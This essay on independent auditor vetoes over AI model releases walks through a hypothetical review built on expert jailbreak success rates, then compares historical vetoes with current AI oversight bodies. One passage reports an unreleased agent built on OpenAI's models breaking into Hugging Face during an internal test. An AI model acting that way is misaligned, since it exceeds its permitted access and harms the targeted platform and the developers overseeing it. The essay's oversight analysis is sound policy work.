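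The case for a veto is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because an emergency order would come too late.

### A thirty-day review

Suppose an independent auditor has 30 days to review a new model, can extend the review once by 30 days, and can veto the model's release. The developer has to show that no more than 2% of attempts by experts to get dangerous biological advice from the model will succeed. The timetable follows Gottheimer's bill, and the rest of the example is invented.

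**Days 1 to 8.** The developer hands over the model, its test results, its training records and its plans for who will get access. The auditor notices that the logs of one failed test are missing and receives them on day 8.

**Days 9 to 18.** The auditor's specialists make 40 attempts a day, or 400 in total. Twelve succeed, which is 3%. The developer objects that eight of the twelve answers contain only information already in textbooks. If the developer is right, only four attempts succeeded, or 1%.

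**Days 19 to 24.** Outside experts read the eight disputed answers and judge five dangerous. This brings the total to nine successes out of 400, or 2.25%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to a little over 4%.

The auditor can now clear the release, block it, or clear it with conditions, such as letting vetted laboratories use the model while the developer improves its safeguards. The choice depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the auditor has to prove that the model breaks the limit, it must clear the release, because the true rate may well be below 2%. If the developer has to prove that the model meets the limit, the auditor can block the release.

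Suppose the auditor extends the review. The developer installs a stricter filter, and the specialists make 1,200 attempts against it, 40 a day for the full 30 days. Twelve attempts succeed, or 1%. With a sample this large, a true success rate above 2% is unlikely, so the general release goes ahead after day 60.

The default rule matters when the auditor does not finish by the deadline. If the release can then go ahead, the developer gains by handing over its logs late. If the release is blocked instead, a slow auditor can delay it even when the developer has cooperated. A fairer rule would pause the deadline while evidence is missing, as Kelsey in effect did with Merrell.

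An appeal would not help the developer much. If an appeal took 30 days, like a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, a developer blocked on day 30 would get a decision at about the time it could have had a better filter approved. Most developers would fix the filter rather than appeal, even if they thought the auditor was wrong.

Meanwhile the company's staff can keep using the model, perhaps to help build its successor, unless the veto covers internal use. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A veto over public release would not have prevented this. But a complete ban on internal use would stop the developer from testing the model or fixing its safeguards, so limiting what the model can connect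 to would make more sense.

### If the auditor could only advise

With the same evidence, an advisory auditor would report on day 24 that 2.25% of attempts had succeeded and recommend a stricter filter. The developer could stand by its own figure of 1% and release the model on day 31. If people made 1,000 serious attempts to misuse it in the following month, about 22 would succeed at the auditor's rate and about 10 at the developer's. But customers would get the model a month earlier.

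| What the auditor concludes | With a veto | With advice only |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are good enough | Release on day 31 | Release on day 31 |
| The filter needs work | General release after day 60 | Release on day 31, with or without a new filter |
| Nothing, because time runs out on day 60 | Depends on the default rule | Already released on day 31 |
| The model is far too dangerous | No release | The developer decides, unless a government steps in |

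The real difference could be smaller than the one in the table. An advisory auditor might have received the missing logs on the first day, because the developer would have had less to fear from sharing them. If the auditor published its report before the launch, large customers might also refuse to buy the model until it had a better filter.

If 80 of the 400 attempts had succeeded, most developers would have delayed the release without being forced to. A veto changes the outcome mainly when the result is borderline or the repair is expensive, and borderline results are also where the auditor is most likely to be wrong. A veto would also matter for a developer willing to release the model even after 80 successes, because advice would not stop it.

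## What made the vetoes work or fail

No AI auditor has held a veto like the one in the thirty-day example, so the best evidence on how it would work comes from vetoes in other fields and from the few that cover AI.

| Veto | What it could block | Who chose and paid the veto holder | Information | Who enforced it | Override and default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA and thalidomide | Sale of a drug | Government | Company's file, medical journals | Federal government | Sale allowed after 60 days' silence | Never went on sale, but trial supplies did harm |
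| Ukraine's anti-corruption court | Candidates for judge | International bodies nominated; state and donors paid | Candidates' finances, interviews | Ukrainian law, backed by IMF and EU money | No override; candidate is out | 39 candidates kept out in 2018–19; empty posts in 2026 |
| Liberia's GEMAP | Spending by four state enterprises and the budget office | Donors | Vouchers, bank records | President and donors | A joint committee could settle disputes; payment blocked | Tighter payment controls; fraud continued elsewhere |
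| Teamsters, 1989–91 | Headquarters' spending, contracts and appointments | Court chose; union paid | A separate investigator | Federal judge | Union could go to court; decision went ahead | Expulsions did more than the veto |
| EU certifiers and PIP | Sale of breast implants | Manufacturer | Paperwork, announced visits | National authorities | Manufacturer could try another certifier; sale blocked | Unapproved silicone on sale for about nine years |
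| FAA and the 737 MAX | Use of the plane by airlines | Government, but Boeing picked and paid most of the checkers | What Boeing disclosed | Federal government | Managers could overrule engineers; plane blocked | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board | AI releases | The two companies | What they submitted | Nobody outside | Not public | Microsoft reportedly bypassed it |
| OpenAI's safety committee | AI releases | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI's own safety work | Attorneys general, if they act | Nonprofit's board can replace members; release goes ahead | Not public |
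| Commerce Department and Fable 5 | Foreigners' access to two models | Government | Amazon's findings | Federal government | Narrow grounds for appeal; access blocked | Offline for 19 days over a disputed danger |
| China's filing system | Public launch of a chatbot | Government | Company's tests, a trial of the service | Internet regulator | Launch blocked | Over 700 approvals; refusals unpublished |
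| European Commission | Sale of general-purpose models | EU | Documents, its own evaluations | Fines | Company can go to court; sale continues | No known withdrawals |

Eleven cases are too few to show which of the seven yes-or-no conditions matter most, because the conditions can combine in 128 ways and many of the cases differ in several at once. But a single case can still show how a missing condition let a bad decision through, and a counter-example can show that a veto sometimes works without that condition.

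### Ways round the veto

It is much easier to check people who still need an approval than people who already have what they want. A candidate for Ukraine's anti-corruption court who stays away from a joint session does not become a judge, but according to U4, many long-serving judges in other courts avoided their integrity assessments by not turning up.

A veto can do a great deal of good even if it doesn't block all access. Some Americans still got thalidomide through trial supplies or from abroad despite Frances Kelsey's veto, but far fewer took it than would have if it had been on ordinary sale.

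PIP's gap was large enough to make its certificate worthless, because the company could change the silicone in any implant it liked. A gap's seriousness therefore depends on how much can get through it and whether the worst proposals are the most likely to get through.

### Independence from the overseen body

The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest support for choosing and paying checkers independently of the organisation they check, although the more honest reports there can't be attributed to independence alone.

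Who can dismiss the checker may matter more than who pays. The United Auto Workers pays its monitor but can't dismiss him, and he has kept publishing damaging reports about its president. The Teamsters' later investigator criticised the union's board and did not get another term.

Independence from the overseen body also doesn't guarantee good judgement. The Commerce Department was independent of Anthropic, yet it took Fable 5 offline, and the public evidence for that decision looks weak. People outside the overseen body may also want to control the veto holder. U4 describes how a Ukrainian prosecutor general tried to put his own first deputy on the commission that would select the chief anti-corruption prosecutor. Journalists and campaigners exposed the attempt, the EU objected, and more neutral members eventually joined the commission.

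### Skill, time and information

The FAA had the legal power to keep the 737 MAX on the ground, but the office that oversaw Boeing did not know how MCAS had changed. Kelsey also knew less than the company she was checking, but Merrell had the burden of proof, and she could recognise weak evidence.

A reviewer can have some effect even with very little time. Liberia's budget adviser had perhaps five minutes for each request, and ministries still learned to send complete paperwork.

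A body with too little capacity can also leave assessments undone. U4 reports that Ukraine's judicial commission held only one interview in March 2025 as part of its assessment of sitting judges, though it had about 1,800 sitting or future judges to assess. The commission was running several competitions at the same time, and local and appeal courts had 2,150 vacant posts in 2024.

### An enforcer with something to withhold

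Anthropic thought the Commerce Department was wrong about Fable but switched it off the same evening. Microsoft reportedly ignored the board it shared with OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's money and computers. The two vetoes differed in many ways, but the simplest explanation for their different outcomes is that only the Commerce Department could impose serious penalties.

A powerful enforcer is not enough to make a veto work. The board of monitors that a federal court set up for the Teamsters in 1958 was ineffective, and the IMF and the EU could not get Ukraine's parliament to vote for Constitutional Court candidates it disliked.

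Outside pressure also tends to fade. Ciorciari argues that overwhelming pressure can sometimes hold a reluctant government to a deal, but that such arrangements are very unstable. Courts keep up pressure longer than donors do, which may be one reason the Teamsters' consent decree lasted decades and GEMAP only five years.

### Allies inside

President Sirleaf's support often decided whether a controller in Liberia won an argument. The controllers also had less prominent allies inside the government. Cohen and colleagues noticed that newspaper stories about questionable deals contained details only insiders could have known. Sirleaf had recently approved a law to protect people who disclosed corruption.

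An ally at the top may be of little use if the people below ignore the leader, as William Cumberland found in Peru. An ally lower down needs a way to pass on doubts, and the Boeing representative who asked about the single sensor did not really have one. The Teamsters' leaders fought the court's officers for years, but the officers still expelled dozens of corrupt officials. So a veto holder backed by a strong court can manage without allies at the top, though it still needs people who will give it information.

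### Criteria, reasons and appeals

This condition has the weakest support as a requirement for stopping bad decisions. Ukraine's foreign experts blocked 39 candidates in their first competition, almost five years before parliament authorised a common set of indicators for judging integrity. Commerce's letter to Anthropic worked within hours even though it gave no details of the concern behind it.

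Published criteria matter more for detecting a veto holder's mistakes. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives could show that two Ukrainian bodies had reached opposite conclusions about the same flat, but only because both had left a record. Nobody can check the decisions of OpenAI's safety committee in this way. Giving reasons also helps honest applicants fix problems.

Appeals are harder to judge because allies of the overseen body may control the courts. U4 describes Kyiv's District Administrative Court, which Ukraine has since abolished, as a compromised court that frequently overturned reforms. A broad right to appeal vetoes to that court would have let it override them. But without any appeal, a candidate who loses a career through a misunderstanding has no remedy. A reasonable compromise would be to limit appeals to a short list of grounds and have a trustworthy court decide them quickly,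 though none of the eleven cases has clearly had all three features.

### A plan for the veto's end

Liberia ended its foreign co-signatures well in at least one respect, because it still required a second signature, now from experienced Liberian controllers. But other donors and civil society groups complained that USAID had not coordinated the transfer with them.

A temporary veto needs a plan for what will replace it as well as an end date. Ukraine's law set an end date for the foreign experts' role, but parliament had to extend their mandate in 2024 because nothing of similar strength was ready to replace them. The Teamsters' administrator lost his veto after the 1991 election, but this did little harm because an independent review board carried on with the investigations. The FDA has never needed an end date. Planning for the end matters mainly when the arrangement is meant to be temporary,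 as it usually is when foreigners hold power inside a state.

### Refusing is not choosing

A veto holder can keep a bad judge off a court but cannot make a parliament appoint a good one. Ukraine's Advisory Group cleared 17 candidates for the Constitutional Court, and only four became judges. A similar problem affects the choice of director for Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau. The selection commission sends the government three names, so it can make sure that all three are acceptable but can't make the government pick the best. U4 reports that, according to civil society experts, politicians designed this rule to leave room for bargaining and to improve a loyal candidate's chances.

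Repeated refusals can push people towards a better choice. After officials and the press criticised how Liberia's port authority had evaluated bids to run the port, the top three bidders had to bid again, and the second round followed the agreed procedure more closely. This works when the organisation being overseen badly wants to go ahead. Merrell wanted to sell its pill, so it kept sending the FDA more evidence. Ukrainian politicians who were happy with an empty seat had no such reason to find a better candidate.

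AI developers are much more like Merrell. They lose money while a model's release is delayed, so a refusal gives them a strong reason to fix whatever the reviewer objects to. But they may fix only what the reviewer can see.

### States that invite outsiders in

In most of the state cases, the government had agreed to be overseen, so vetoes may look effective because only governments that already want reform accept them.

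In *Governance Delegation Agreements*, Matanock (2014) studied states that signed treaties giving outsiders legal authority for a fixed time. Under full delegation, the outsiders' decisions take precedence over the state's own. Partial delegation is closer to a veto, because the two sides decide jointly and each generally needs the other's agreement.

Matanock argues that governments give up only as much authority as their loss of money or order forces them to. A collapsing state accepts full delegation, while a stronger one bargains for joint authority. Full delegation should work better for complex tasks, such as restoring the rule of law, because one organisation can coordinate the police, prosecutors and courts. Joint authority should be enough for simpler tasks, such as winning particular court cases.

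| | Solomon Islands | Papua New Guinea | Guatemala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' authority | Full, from 2003 | Joint, from 2005 | Joint, from 2007 |
| Simple tasks | – | Some evidence of successful prosecutions | 7 convictions in 11 joint prosecutions |
| Murder rate | Fell from 17.6 to 4.3 per 100,000 in a year | No sudden fall | No clear change |

The commission in Guatemala took few cases, but its record in court is impressive because it deliberately chose hard ones, in a country where fewer than one in ten serious crimes normally led to a conviction. However, the government and legislature rejected many of the institutional reforms it proposed.

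The Solomon Islands figures, which appear to favour full delegation, need careful interpretation. The murder rates up to 2003 come from the country's statistics office and the later ones from a UN agency, so the sudden fall coincides with the change of source. Matanock believes that the two sources are comparable, and other measures of order also improved. The mission also sent more than 2,000 people to a country of under half a million. Papua New Guinea had nearly six million inhabitants, and Australia scaled back its programme there when the two countries settled on joint authority. Money and staff may therefore explain the difference in results as much as legal power does.

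Matanock also compared 15 cases in which the government consented to a UN mission after a civil war with 15 similar cases without such a mission. Fighting resumed in 4 of the cases with a mission and 9 of those without. When Matanock used another researcher's classification of three missions, fighting still resumed less often in the cases with a mission, but the difference could have been due to chance.

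The distinction between simple and complex tasks is probably the most useful part of this work for understanding vetoes. Outsiders have often managed fairly simple tasks, such as refusing a payment or a candidate. A veto gives them little power to carry out complex ones, such as reforming a whole port or court system. Even full authority doesn't reliably work, since American receivers ran entire customs services in Latin America without increasing revenue.

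### Did the veto work, or did reformers accept it?

A veto that does nothing can look very effective if the governments that accept it are mostly those that already want reform. Suppose that 10 governments want reform and 10 do not, and that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second will improve with or without a veto. If all 10 willing governments and 2 of the unwilling ones accept a veto, about 52% of the governments with a veto will improve, compared with 10% of those without one.

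Liberia's transitional government and the Teamsters accepted outside control under pressure, which does not fit this picture well. The United Nations describes how Liberia's government accepted GEMAP only after it realised that donors might really halt all aid. The Teamsters settled on the eve of a racketeering trial, according to Courthouse News. The Los Angeles Times' *Racketeering Case Settlement Is Seen as Moving Teamsters Toward Mainstream* reports that their president, William McCarthy, was the last of the 11 union defendants to sign and said he accepted the terms "reluctantly". Ciorciari finds that deals to share sovereignty usually come from grudging compromises like these.

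But the people who sign an agreement may not be the ones who carry it out. Liberia's reluctant transitional government had left office by the time the controllers arrived, and Sirleaf's government did want reform. A brief from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2008) reports that her finance minister, Antoinette Sayeh, called GEMAP only one part of a much broader set of reforms and stressed the president's leadership. Sayeh had reason to credit her own government, but Cohen and colleagues, whom the main donor had hired, also advised starting such programmes only with open and convincing support from the most senior leaders.

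Ukraine allows a better comparison because the same judicial commission dealt with two groups at roughly the same time. It often overrode an advisory council, but it could not override a veto by foreign experts. The commission's willingness to reform can't have differed much between the two, so the veto itself probably made a difference, though the experts' smaller caseload may also have helped.

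The evidence therefore suggests that a veto itself affects the decisions it covers. Whether the whole institution improves seems to depend much more on who runs it. No one can say how much the veto and the leadership each contribute, because nobody has assigned vetoes at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. The evidence also covers mostly short periods. Matanock, for example, looked only at what missions achieved while they were active.

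### From states to AI companies

Consent to an outside veto should matter less for AI companies than it did for Guatemala's government, because a legislature can impose a veto on them. Guatemala's government could withdraw its consent to the UN commission by revoking its staff's visas and letting its mandate lapse. A company can't withdraw from a law in this way, though it can lobby against it, sue or move abroad.

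Even an organisation that isn't sovereign can lose something valuable under outside control. Borowski (2024), in *Union Autonomy and Federal Intrusion*, argues that racketeering suits and court supervision weaken the autonomy that unions need to grow and to give employees power. Borowski proposes relying more on compliance, drawing on federal sentencing guidelines and an Environmental Protection Agency audit programme. That would be less intrusive, but a union's leaders may interfere with internal oversight. The head of the Teamsters' own anti-corruption unit resigned and accused the union's president of obstructing it.

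An AI company has a weaker claim to self-government than a union or a state, because union members and citizens can vote for their leaders, while most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote in the company that built it.

An AI developer's commercial worries are more serious. An auditor who leaks a Ukrainian judge's bank records harms one family, whereas the theft of a model through an auditor's access gives a rival or a criminal the whole product. Competition also makes delay more harmful. A developer that waits a month may lose customers for good, while an empty seat on Ukraine's anti-corruption court slows trials, but no rival court is trying to take its cases.

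The most important difference is how quickly the thing under review can change. Most of what Ukraine's foreign experts learned about a judge in 2019 was presumably still true years later, but a developer can change a model's filters, instructions or tools the day after a review. PIP is a closer comparison than any judge, because it got a certificate for one product and sold another. An auditor can check fairly easily that the model's weights are the ones it tested, but it would also have to track everything the developer has built around them.

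A judicial candidate also can't hear cases before the experts decide, but a model can write code or run experiments for its developer for months before a veto over public release applies.

Vetting AI models is easier than vetting judges in one respect, because some mistaken approvals can be quickly reversed. Judges are hard to remove once appointed, so most of the value of vetting them comes beforehand. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did, so a mistaken approval is less serious for such a model than for one whose weights anybody can download.

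### How present AI arrangements measure up

Judged by what is public, no present arrangement meets all seven conditions.

| | No easy way round | Independent | Skill, time and information | Enforcer | Allies inside | Criteria, reasons, appeal | Plan for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft's board | Poor | Poor | Unknown | Poor | Unknown | Poor | Unknown |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial | Unknown | Poor | Unknown |
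| Anthropic's trust | Poor | Partial | Poor | Partial | Unknown | Poor | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Poor | Good | Good for hacking | None | Partial | Partial | Not needed |
| US government | Partial | Good | Good for hacking | Good | Unknown | Poor | Poor |
| China's regulator | Partial | Good | Good for banned content | Good | Unknown | Partial | Not needed |
| European Commission | Partial | Good | Unknown | Good | Unknown | Partial | Not needed |

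"Independent" here means independent of the developer. The US government rates well on this, although politics may influence its decisions. The trust and the British institute have no veto over releases, so a developer can easily go ahead without them. For permanent regulators, the last column matters less than a clear rule about what ends a particular block. The Commerce Department never explained how the risks from Fable had changed.

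Most entries in the column on allies are unknown because outsiders rarely learn what a developer's staff think of a release. The best-known evidence is discouraging, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023. But that dispute was about who should run the company, and an engineer who supported Altman might still report a failed safety test. Staff could at least report problems easily to outside evaluators with desks in the office, which Anthropic and OpenAI have offered.

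The UK AI Security Institute has shown that it can test a model well and publish what it finds, but it can't stop a release. The US Commerce Department can stop one within hours, but no rule made it consult its own testers before it acted against Fable. Requiring officials to get a technical assessment first, and to publish their reasons soon afterwards, would combine these strengths without a new institution. This would not help much with a model that a developer is still using only in-house, because neither country's testers have a general right to examine one.
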